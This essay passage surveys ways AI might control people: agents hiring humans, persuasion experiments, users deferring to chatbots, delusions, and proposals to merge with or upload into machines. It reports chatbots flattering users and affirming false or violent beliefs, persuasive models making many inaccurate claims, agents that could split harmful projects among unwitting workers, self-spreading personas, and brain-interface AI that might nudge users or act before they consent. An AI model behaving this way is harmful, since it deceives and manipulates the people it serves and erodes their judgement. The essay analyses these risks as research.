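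A lawyer's commentary, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), adds two questions from outside criminal law: who the worker has a contract with, since an agent cannot be sued for unpaid wages, and whether the worker is an employee. A program may specify a task very exactly, and the more exactly it does so, the less the worker looks like an independent contractor. The commentary also warns that an agent could divide a harmful project among strangers who each see only one ordinary errand.

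Strict liability for workers seems harsh if the problem is that they couldn't have known. The payments are a more promising place to start. JURIST found that by July RentAHuman was settling them through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which can normally be traced to an account holder. That person may not be guilty of anything, but the police would at least have a name, and a rule making account holders responsible for what their agents buy would cover many of Krook's cases.

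### Experiments on political opinion

A machine can pay people only if it has money. Persuasion is cheaper, and researchers have measured it much more carefully. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models set up to change their minds, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and a typical conversation lasted about nine minutes.

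A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions about 40% further than a short written message by the same model. When the researchers combined the methods that had worked best, opinions shifted by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. These are large effects for political persuasion. The effect of conversations with GPT-4o faded over time, with between 36% and 42% of it remaining after a month.

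The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence increased their persuasiveness by 27%, and extra training for persuasion increased it by up to 51%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point on average. The most persuasive models were also less accurate, and in the strongest combination almost a third of the factual claims were wrong. A listener who sensibly changes their mind in response to evidence has no quick way to check twenty claims in nine minutes.

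Opinions about candidates were harder to change, at least in the United States. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. The American shifts were presumably smaller because voters there had already heard most of the arguments about Trump.

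*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026) reports two experiments with nearly 15,000 people, in which conversations with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition, an act that takes almost no effort, by about 20 percentage points. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so the big opinion studies may be a poor guide to how well a chatbot could get people to act.

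All these participants had agreed to join a study, usually for money, and they read what the model wrote. Outside a study, people can close the window, and most would probably rather not argue with a campaign's chatbot. But the experiments lasted minutes, while some people talk to a chatbot every day for months about things they care about much more than tax policy.

### Users who hand over their judgement

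Anthropic has looked for signs that users give up their own judgement in ordinary conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI system to classify about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They distinguished three kinds of harm: the chatbot might confirm a false belief, make a moral judgement that the user should have made, or take over a decision so fully that the user acted against their own values.

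The severe form of the first kind appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, the second in 1 in 2,100 and the third in 1 in 6,000. Mild forms appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. The rates were higher for personal subjects such as relationships, where users would ask whether a partner was manipulative or send a message exactly as the chatbot had written it. Some later told the chatbot that they regretted sending the message and that it hadn't sounded like them.

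These rates measure only the potential for harm, because the researchers could see the conversations but not what happened afterwards. The rates also come from one company's product and rely on an AI system's classifications. Users asked the chatbot what to do and accepted the answer, and the chatbot generally wasn't pursuing a plan of its own. Users rated these conversations higher than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's judgement or advice, but stayed high when users had come to believe something false. A company that trained its chatbot on user ratings alone would therefore reward some of the behaviour it should want to prevent.

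### Delusions and personas that spread

In a few reported cases, people have lost touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to them, because talking to one feels so much like talking to a person.

The clinical evidence is still limited. Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published a case report in 2025 about a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also slept very little and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose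 chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, including by worsening delusions. The search probably missed some cases because staff don't routinely ask about chatbots, and it couldn't show that chatbots caused the harm in the cases it found.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which amounts to several hundred thousand people. But around 0.3% of people have schizophrenia, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many with psychosis, whether or not it makes anyone ill. The figure is better evidence of how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT than of how it affects them.

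Press accounts give far more detail but are much harder to generalise from. The best-documented case is probably that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours over three weeks in 2025 talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory he believed he had discovered. Reporters at *The New York Times* read the whole conversation. Brooks asked dozens of times whether the idea was real, and the chatbot kept assuring him it was. With its encouragement, he wrote to warn security agencies. He finally described the theory to a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him the theory was almost certainly wrong.

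Krook recounts the prosecution of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man who told a companion chatbot on the app Replika in 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan wise. Police arrested Chail with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle, and the judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason he had gone ahead.

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, Adele Lopez collected posts by people, mostly users of GPT-4o, whose chatbots had taken on a persona that talked about spirals, recursion and its own awakening. The users treated the persona as a partner and posted its writings online for it. Some of these writings were manifestos for AI rights, and others were "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez compares the persona to a parasite because it spreads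 through the user's work, whether or not the user benefits.

If the account is right, these people were carrying messages for a machine without pay, which is close to what the view predicts. But Lopez's evidence is anecdotal. It consists of public posts by people who wanted an audience. It includes no estimate of how many other users met the same persona and got bored, and no medical information beyond what people chose to reveal. The spread also doesn't require the machine to have any aim. A model trained on a lot of mystical writing could produce similar personas for many people, and the texts that users liked enough to copy would be the ones that spread.

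### Whether people can refuse

One objection is that all of this is ordinary influence. Employers offer people money and advertisers try to persuade them, and people refuse both every day. Hardly any of the evidence shows an outcome that would have been the same if the person had objected. Rogers didn't deliver the flowers, and the only consequence was more messages. More than half of the effect in the British experiments was gone after a month. Even Brooks, who was much more deeply involved, freed himself by asking for a second opinion.

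People who take the risk seriously reply that machines differ from other persuaders in their scale, in how well they can tailor a message to each person, and in how many vulnerable people they reach. Scale does matter, but mainly because it could let a machine control what happens without controlling any of the people who make it happen. If a worker refuses a job and the agent offers it to the next of 787,000 profiles, the job gets done even though everyone remains free to refuse. A chatbot that moved two voters in a hundred could decide a close election, although every one of those voters was free to ignore it. Human employers and campaigns also get results this way, but they have to pay for every conversation, and their staff may refuse to take part.

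Evidence that tailoring arguments to a person makes them more persuasive is weaker than many people expect. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had 900 people debate either a person or the model. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates where one side did better. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over people. The much larger British study found almost no benefit from tailoring. However, both studies used only a few pieces of personal information, and a chatbot that somebody has told their worries to every evening for a year would have much more.

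The reply is most convincing about vulnerable users. An average shift of a few points could hide a handful of people who changed completely, and someone who is already losing touch with reality will find it hard to refuse a chatbot that agrees with everything they say. Refusing is also harder for people who are poor, who have lost the skill to manage without the machine, or who work for an institution that no longer needs people. For most users, though, today's chatbots have a fairly modest influence rather than control.

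A long experiment could settle much of this. Volunteers would list a few harmless things they did not want to be talked into, such as giving up a hobby or joining a particular club. For several months, an AI system would try to talk half of them into these things, and skilled human persuaders would try with the other half. All the volunteers would get regular reminders of what was going on and a bonus for holding out. The objection that AI persuasion is ordinary influence would stand if people resisted the AI about as well as they resisted the humans, but it would be hard to maintain if many more gave in to the AI despite the reminders and the bonus. Pay would need a separate test, in which an AI agent with a budget and no human help tried to complete a harmless project by hiring strangers. Some of its instructions would be ones a careful worker ought to question, and the test would measure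 how many workers did.

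## The view that people should merge with machines to avoid being ruled by them

Some technologists expect machines to become far more capable than people, and conclude that people should merge with them. They reason that a machine could not rule a person from outside if it were part of that person. The two would usually be connected by a brain-computer interface (BCI), and several of the best-known supporters of merging have started or joined companies that hope to sell one.

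### Altman's argument from rivalry

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the argument its best-known form in a short 2017 essay, *The Merge*. He argues that superhuman AI is coming and probably can't be stopped, because scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. Two species will come into conflict if they want something only one of them can have, and he expects both people and AI to want to be the dominant species. People would presumably lose, because they would be less intelligent. Altman wants to prevent this conflict by joining the two sides into "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In the alternative he describes, people start up digital intelligence, much as a small program starts up a computer, and then fade into a side branch of evolution.

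A merge in Altman's sense could mean electrodes in the brain, or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. In 2017 he thought it had been going on for a few years, because phones determined what people did and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines determined what they thought. In his view, people then improved the algorithms, which changed people further. Gradual processes are hard to notice, and he wanted the world to start coordinating early.

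The strongest argument for merging is that it would avoid a problem most other safety plans share. Those plans depend on keeping a very intelligent system obedient for as long as it exists, however much more intelligent it becomes. If a merge worked, nobody would need to keep the system obedient, because its goals would be the person's own. Each improvement in AI would make people more capable instead of leaving them further behind. Someone who believes that AI can't be stopped, and can't be controlled from outside forever, has few other options.

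The step from one species to one team is weak, however. Humans have always been one species and have fought each other throughout their history, so merged people with different implants and different employers might do the same. Altman's evidence that the merge has begun also seems to count against merging, because it sounds more like being managed by another company's software than joining a team. He writes that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms and was becoming extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. He also writes that the algorithms optimise for whatever their creators tell them to.

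### Musk's argument from bandwidth

Elon Musk launched the implant company Neuralink in 2016 with what Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) calls the express mission of getting ahead of superhuman intelligence. Fortune (2022) quotes his view that people will be left behind even if AI turns out to be benign, but that with a brain-machine interface "we can actually go along for the ride". (Passengers go along for the ride too, so the phrase leaves open who would be driving.)

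Musk explained his reasoning at more length in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He thinks people are already cyborgs, because their phones and computers work as an extra layer of the mind, but that the connection is too slow. A speaker has to compress an idea into a few syllables, and the listener may not recover quite the same idea from them. Musk puts human output at less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. For an AI that can communicate at terabits per second, he says, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree", and the AI would get bored waiting. Even if a machine did not get bored, anyone relying on it would have a reason to stop making it wait for people. Neuralink's long-term aim is therefore to increase how much information can pass between brain and computer each second. Musk thought implants might reach a megabit per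 second in about five years.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Musk based his estimate on the point that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates that many tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. This counts each token as one bit, although a word usually carries several. Someone who spoke 20,000 words in a day, at 10 bits a word, would average about 2.3 bits per second, including the hours asleep. The estimate is therefore probably a little low, but the difference is tiny compared with a terabit.

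Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, made a more careful estimate of about 10 bits per second for human behaviour during a task. They count only information that changes the outcome, so pressing a key harder adds nothing because the text stays the same. A good typist who manages 120 words a minute presses about 10 keys a second. Each letter of ordinary English carries only about one bit, because the letters before it make it fairly easy to guess, so the total is about 10 bits per second. Matt Angle, of the implant company Paradromics, gives a higher figure of about 40 bits per second for speech in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* puts a good-quality YouTube stream at roughly 8 million bits per second.

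| What the figure measures | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A person's communication, averaged over a day | Under 1 | Musk |
| Behaviour during a task | About 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speech | About 40 | Angle |
| An implant in about five years, as hoped in 2024 | 1 million | Musk |
| A YouTube stream | 8 million | Caltech Magazine |
| Data gathered by the human senses | About 1 billion | Zheng and Meister |

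The low rates may weaken Musk's argument, though they seem to support it. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for typing, moving, perceiving and remembering, which use very different parts of the body. If the mouth and hands were holding back a much faster mind, tasks that hardly involve them should be faster. Scientific American concludes that Musk would probably be disappointed if he succeeded. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink with an enormous number of channels might be about as fast as a phone call.

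Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, explains why adding electrodes to a brain implant might do little to help a person communicate faster. More electrodes record more signals, and software can decode more brain states from them, but the person still has to form an intention before there is anything to express. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn next. Practised movements and the sense of touch handle the rest, so reading every muscle command would not speed up the decisions. When a device decodes words, the user also has to confirm what it should send, because brain activity for a word may appear when a person is reading silently or has thought of a remark and decided not to make it. A device that skipped this step and sent its best guess would be faster, but the extra speed, and some of the message, would come from the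 machine.

Jiang expects gains at first and diminishing returns later, and leaves open whether people produce plans or meanings faster than their bodies can express them. Every estimate so far comes from people using ordinary bodies, so answering the question needs an experiment. Paradromics' *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* objects that the conclusion depends on assuming that 10 bits per second captures everything. The company has an interest in the answer, but it could still be right. However, a megabit is 25,000 times even Angle's 40 bits, so people would need to have an extraordinary amount to say that they currently can't.

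The argument is much stronger for people whose bodies really do limit how fast they can communicate. Musk gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who could have talked at ordinary speed through a good implant.

### Kurzweil's version and the companies

The inventor and Google researcher Ray Kurzweil has predicted a merger for decades, though fear plays a smaller part in his thinking. In his books, he predicts that tiny devices in the brain will eventually connect it to computers elsewhere, and that people will become vastly more intelligent by 2045. He treats AI as an extension of human civilisation rather than a rival species. At an event in September 2026, Kurzweil said that the point of humans was to "expand who we are" (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, *Fortune*). He also described smartphones as a barrier that slows people's access to AI,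 and said he ultimately wanted to merge the phone with the brain.

At the event, Kurzweil was announced as a new adviser to Subsense, a company in Palo Alto. Subsense wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles, which a cap with magnetic coils would steer to parts of the brain to read or stimulate neurons. The company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap shown at the event was a non-working mock-up.

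Neuralink is much further along, but its products are still medical. According to Oreskovic, roughly a dozen people have its implants, which they mostly use to control computers despite paralysis. Contrary Research reports that the company plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown that the technology is consistently safe. Musk wanted to move sooner. In the 2024 interview, he proposed giving paralysed patients a faster connection than healthy people have, since they would be having surgery anyway.

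Merge Labs, whose name recalls the essay, came out of secrecy in January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives its mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence and lists Altman, who also runs OpenAI, among the co-founders "in a personal capacity". The company plans to reach neurons with ultrasound and molecular engineering instead of surgery. It raised about $250 million in its first round, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) names Bain Capital and the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell among the reported investors. *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (Gülen, 2026) says OpenAI invested the most, at a valuation of $850 million, but *OpenAI rockets $250 million into Altman's Merge Labs brain-AI bridge* (Çelebi, 2026) attributes the claim about OpenAI's share to an unnamed source.

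That is a lot of money for a first funding round, but it pays for research into an interface, which is only one part of merging with a machine. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) summarise Musk's reasoning and remark that it is much less clear how people would augment themselves so radically.

### Whether the machine part would decide

Suppose a manager takes five minutes to settle a question with the help of an AI system, spending one minute reading and typing and four thinking. A perfect link between the manager's brain and the system would save only the one minute. If the system could settle the question by itself in a second, the manager would still take 240 times as long, and a rival firm that left the decision to its machine would have a large advantage. A faster link would not remove the pressure to leave decisions to machines, and might increase it by making their answers easier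 to accept.

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that sending more data into the brain would do little to speed up thinking unless the parts of the brain that interpret it improved as well. The human eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain is specialised for making sense of them. Since the parts that would need improving include nearly the whole brain, the upgrade would amount to a "whole brain prosthesis", or human-level AI. Anyone who could build that would not need to implant it. Bostrom also doubted that healthy people would accept the risks of surgery for benefits they could mostly get by using a computer outside the body.

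Serruya makes the same point in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* by comparing people with bonobos. Bonobos have roughly the same eyes, ears and hands as people, and so roughly the same bandwidth, but their brains are organised differently. Serruya writes that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that somebody could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but say the racing car would come first. They favour making people more intelligent, but don't expect it to happen fast enough.

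Supporters of merging sometimes point to chess, where for some years a person working with a program could beat a program alone. But the programs kept improving, and a human partner now adds little. *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an undated set of slides in favour of merging, assumes a similar outcome. In the slides, the silicon part of the merged person starts out weaker than the biological part, overtakes it as bandwidth rises, and finally replaces it, with the assurance that "it's all still you". Whether it would still be you is a question about identity and control that higher bandwidth doesn't settle.

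Musk's more interesting reply is that the cleverer part of a mind doesn't have to be in charge. He says the cortex does the thinking and planning, but mostly in the service of the older limbic system, which drives desires for things like food and sex. A layer of AI could serve both in the same way, with people supplying the will. Neuroscientists would find this picture of the brain rather crude. A larger problem is that the cortex and the limbic system evolved together and share one body, so they die together. An AI layer that a company trains and updates wouldn't depend on the person's survival in this way. Musk suggests that a benign AI might try to make the human limbic system happy, but a very similar goal leads Bostrom's imaginary machine to put electrodes in people's pleasure centres.

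The reply does show that staying in charge may not require much bandwidth. A passenger can direct a taxi across a city with one address, spoken in a few seconds. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from around the start of 2024, imagines each person as the chief executive of a huge organisation of AI workers, limited mainly by the quality of the goals that person chooses. Ten bits per second could be enough for that job, but only if the workers reliably do what the executive means, and in that case a keyboard is enough. A faster connection to unreliable workers gives them better access to the executive.

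### A model of implants and added brain tissue

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, uses a formal model to try to work out which kind of human augmentation could keep up with AI. The model compares implants, brain organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells) joined to the brain, and a hybrid of the two. It contains no data, so its conclusions depend entirely on its assumptions.

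Suppose an implant can add to a natural brain's processing capacity by connecting it to a machine, an organoid can add more, and both additions can grow without limit. Suppose also that AI ability grows exponentially and that people accept only as much augmentation as they need to stay competitive.

The first risk concerns what Kitamura calls consent authenticity, or whether a person's decisions remain their own. The model assumes the user's brain must do any processing that directly determines whether consent is valid. The amount of such processing a person with an implant can manage, *C*, depends on the brain's capacity, *H*, and the flow of information between brain and machine, *F*. This gives *C* = *g*(*H*, *F*), where *g* rises with both. The brain has to handle that flow, so *F* can't exceed *H*, and *C* can't exceed *g*(*H*, *H*). The machine's capacity, *M*, does not appear in that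 limit, so a more powerful machine can't raise the limit on how much the person can authentically agree to.

Kitamura assumes that the second risk, to identity, is zero without an organoid and rises with the organoid's size. A hybrid gets some of its capacity from the machine, so it needs less organoid tissue than an organoid-only system of equal capacity and has a lower identity risk.

In Kitamura's account, natural brains are good enough until AI overtakes them. People can then use implants, organoids or both. After AI passes the limit on consent, only organoids or hybrids of organoids and implants can keep up. Kitamura prefers the hybrid because it balances the two risks better.

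Suppose *g* adds its two inputs, so that the limit for implants is 2*H*. Implants then keep people competitive only until AI is twice as capable as a natural brain. If AI doubled in ability every year, that would be one year after it matched a natural brain. When AI reached 10 times the capacity of a brain, a hybrid would need organoid tissue worth 4 brains, and an organoid-only system would need 9. At 100 times, the figures would be 49 and 99. The hybrid needs about half as much tissue, but the amount still grows without limit, and the identity risk grows with it.

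The ranking also follows from how the model defines the user. It treats added organoid tissue as part of the brain, so it counts decisions made there as authentic, but not decisions made in silicon. A person might reasonably feel that 49 brains' worth of new tissue was at least as foreign as a chip. The model also assigns implants no identity risk, because it measures that risk only by the size of the organoid. The technology is still a long way off. Kitamura acknowledges that joining organoids and implants is at an early stage, and Serruya argues that in current demonstrations with organoids in dishes, most of the learning happens in the digital decoder, not in the tissue.

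The limit on consent is the useful part, and it doesn't depend on organoids. It restates Bostrom's worry as a limit on how much a person can genuinely decide.

### Russell's objection to surgery as a condition of survival

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell objects that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, something has gone wrong earlier. He would rather fix the technology. In an article based on the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he blames the standard practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, which is also the weakness in Bostrom's smile example. Russell calls this practice bad engineering and wants developers to replace it.

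Part of this objection may not last, because people may be able to merge with machines by buying a device, without having an operation. Subsense and Merge Labs both hope to avoid opening the skull, and Hyperdimensional expects that headbands, earphones and similar devices may be enough.

Russell's point would still apply even if merging required no surgery, since everyone would have to alter themselves to adapt to products that a few companies had chosen to build. Altman answers that somebody will build superhuman AI whatever anyone prefers, and that it is better to have a plan. That would be a good answer if merging could succeed where redesigning AI had failed. But connecting people to a badly designed AI would be unsafe, so developers would have to solve much the same problem first.

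### A misaligned AI inside the link

Any high-bandwidth brain-computer interface will probably need an AI to interpret brain signals, which are noisy and differ from person to person. OpenAI expects such interfaces to benefit from AI operating systems that interpret the user's intent. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) study brain foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of brain data and then adapt to many tasks, and examine what could happen if such a model's goals differed from the user's.

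If a company trained the AI in a brain-computer interface to maximise speed or engagement, the AI might learn to nudge users toward the moods or choices that raise its score. This could happen without anyone intending it, as in Hibbard's example of the AI that operates on the person who rewards it.

A user would have trouble noticing the device's influence. People can see whether they have typed the right letter, but they can't look at their own neural signals to check how a model has interpreted them. The device may act within milliseconds, before anyone can object. People often invent reasons for choices they didn't really make, so a user might defend a decision that came partly from the device. Over months or years, the brain would also adapt to the device, which could make the user more dependent on it or easier to influence.

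Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a paralysed person controlling a robotic arm. A future system could detect brain activity that comes before the person is aware of deciding to reach for something. If its developers rewarded it only for speed, it might move the arm before the person had committed to the movement.

They propose giving the AI the duties of a fiduciary, someone such as a lawyer or doctor who must put a client's interests first. These duties are loyalty, care and confidentiality, and a second system, the guardian model, would enforce them. In the example of the arm, the early signal could make the interface more responsive but couldn't start a movement without a conscious intention. The system would also keep comparing its predictions with what the person then consciously did, and recalibrate itself if they differed.

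This seems a sensible way to build a prosthetic arm, because it is fairly clear whether the person meant to reach. It is harder with moods and opinions, because if the device has already changed what the person wants, its predictions will match the person's later choices perfectly. The guardian is also an AI that the user can't inspect, so somebody has to make sure that it is loyal too, and the law would have to hold the manufacturer to that. The argument is a forecast rather than a report of harm, as current systems need hours of training and the user's cooperation to decode even a rough paraphrase of a person's thoughts.

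Altman complained that he found social media feeds very hard to resist, even though they reached him only through his eyes and he could put his phone down. A company that sold the same kind of product with access to the brain would have more ways to influence users, who could not put it down as they can a phone.

### Implants as tools of the state

Rafferty (2021) is more worried about governments. A human ruler would be in control and would use the machine as an instrument, as with the transmitters in *Prisoners of Power*. Dissent within the population or the ruling party is one of the main weaknesses of a totalitarian state. Ordinary surveillance can track what people do, but a careful opponent can hide what they think. Devices that read the brain might expose that opponent. With devices that also write to the brain, software could scan a population's brain data for hostile thoughts about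 the state and immediately punish each one with pain or fear. It might also stimulate loyalty, or suppress anger so that people couldn't feel it towards the government.

A state that could do this might last indefinitely, because nobody could begin to organise against it. Rafferty therefore calls BCIs an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes a permanent global catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Earlier writing on the dangers of BCIs mostly discussed risks to individuals, such as patients whose devices might be hacked. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan suggested that brain scanning might help dictatorships survive, but he did not consider brain stimulation.

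The technology for this doesn't exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that today's models can't read arbitrary thoughts or decode deep mental states without a lot of cooperation, which a dissident presumably wouldn't give. Commercial headsets give only rough estimates of stress or focus, and muscle movements easily disrupt them. The industry also isn't close to reaching whole populations. Rafferty cites a forecast that the BCI market will be worth $3.85 billion in 2027, which would pay for 385,000 devices at $10,000 each.

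A government might not have to force the devices on people, because the merging view gives them a reason to get the devices voluntarily. If people needed a BCI to keep a job in a world full of AI, most would get one, and a later government could take over the existing network. Rafferty's critics might overlook this route if they object that a government strong enough to force surgery on everyone already has enormous power over them. Companies would have good commercial reasons to store the brain data, and governments, including democratic ones, already demand data from technology companies.

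Some supporters of merging address this. Hyperdimensional argues for stronger legal protection of data about what goes on in people's minds, and raises the question of how warrants and subpoenas should apply to it. Such laws would help in a country whose courts can overrule its government, but would do little in the states Rafferty has in mind. A device that can't write to the brain would protect people better there, but it would rule out much of what Musk and Kurzweil want, since they hope to send information into the brain as well as out.

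### Torres's objection that merging ends humanity as it is

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks that merging with machines would get rid of the humanity it is supposed to save. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), published in *The Nation* in July, starts with a post from that May in which Altman says OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres contrasts this with the 2017 essay, in which Altman writes that people will be the first species to design its own descendants. Torres reads Altman as offering humanity two futures, one in which AI gets rid of people and one in which people survive by turning into something else.

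Most of the article is about the extreme form of merging, in which people upload their minds. Torres argues that uploaded people would have no bodies, would not age, and could share memories so easily that the boundaries between them would blur. They would be a new species, "digital posthumans", and creating them would not mean that biological humanity had survived.

The objection is much weaker against a BCI. Nobody thinks that a paralysed man who moves a cursor with an implant has left the species. Hyperdimensional compares merging to writing, which also changed how people think, and treats merging as a long spectrum with no single moment of crossing over. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who objects to the first step, but it doesn't establish where to stop. The argument from rivalry gives no reason to stop at all, because AI would keep improving and people would have to keep merging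 further to remain on the same team.

Torres also asks who would get to merge, and who would own the computers that merged or uploaded people depended on. Torres expects the very rich to keep most people out. This may be too confident, since companies usually want as many customers as they can get, and phones were also luxuries at first. But Altman's argument still has a gap, because if merging is what protects people from superhuman AI, anyone who can't afford it remains unprotected. There would then be three sides instead of two, made up of AI systems, merged people and everyone else.

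Some people would refuse to merge even if it were free. Hyperdimensional describes the decision as a matter of basic liberty. It expresses hope that people will be able to opt out for medical, religious or other reasons, but doubt that market forces alone would make that possible. The doubt seems justified, because employers could pressure people to get implants, without forcing them, by hiring only those who already had one.

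## The view that people should move their minds into computers

If a person merged with a computer through an implant, the brain would still be the slowest part. To remove that limit, some technologists propose moving the whole mind onto a computer, where it could run faster whenever the hardware improved and would no longer depend on an aging body. This is the most radical answer to the fear that machines will rule people, because the people would be running on machines themselves.

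### Moravec's surgeon

The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known description of transferring a mind into a computer in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots to match human intelligence within about fifty years and then surpass it. This didn't trouble him much, because he thought of them as humanity's children, but he wanted people to be able to keep up.

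In his description, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake under local anaesthetic. It measures the neurons in a thin layer at the surface of the brain and writes a program that behaves as they do. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program. If switching seems to make no difference, the surgeon makes the switch to the program permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer down. Eventually the skull is empty and the program does all the thinking. The surgeon then disconnects the old body, which dies, and gives the mind a new, artificial one. Later versions of the story usually replace one neuron at a time instead of one layer.

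The button is a weaker test than it seems, because a good program would send the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent. The patient would report that nothing had changed, whether or not anything had. This didn't trouble Moravec, because he thought a person was the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and he called the rest "mere jelly".

### Scanning, reconstructing and simulating a brain

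Engineers have mostly followed a different plan, which is to copy the brain in one go instead of replacing it piece by piece. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out this plan in *Whole Brain Emulation* after a workshop in Oxford. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, Sandberg (2013) describes the aim as a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original brain. Its makers might not need to understand how the brain works, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read.

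To scan the brain, technicians first preserve it with chemicals, take it out of the skull, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then reconstructs the wiring by lining up the images and following each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The images show little of the brain's chemistry, so researchers also have to work out how strongly each connection acts, ideally using recordings made while the brain was alive. Finally, a computer simulates the network by calculating from moment to moment which neurons fire, and exchanges signals with a real or virtual body.

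Scanning in this much detail destroys the brain, so the American company Nectome is working on ways to preserve brains, according to Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* Its method combines chemical fixing with cold storage. It has kept fine structure intact in rabbit and pig brains, but it can't keep a brain working or restart it. Anyone preserved this way would rely on strangers, possibly centuries later, to decide whether to run their mind and on what terms.

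A convincing imitation of a person is much easier to make than an emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions very well. But asked about a childhood event that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make something up, because a diary contains far less information than its writer's brain. An emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

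### How far the work has got

The largest brain mapped in full belongs to a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the map in September, after a decade of work. In the same month, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest brain simulation, which ran on a Chinese supercomputer and has as many neurons as a human brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of a mouse's cortex, between these two in size, that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

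| Brain or model | Neurons | Connections | Where the wiring comes from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | 125 million | Images of one animal | Januszewski and Jain |
| Simulation of a mouse's cortex | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Databases of cell types and connections | SciTechDaily |
| Human-sized simulation | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Random, within limits set by brain scans | Feng and colleagues |

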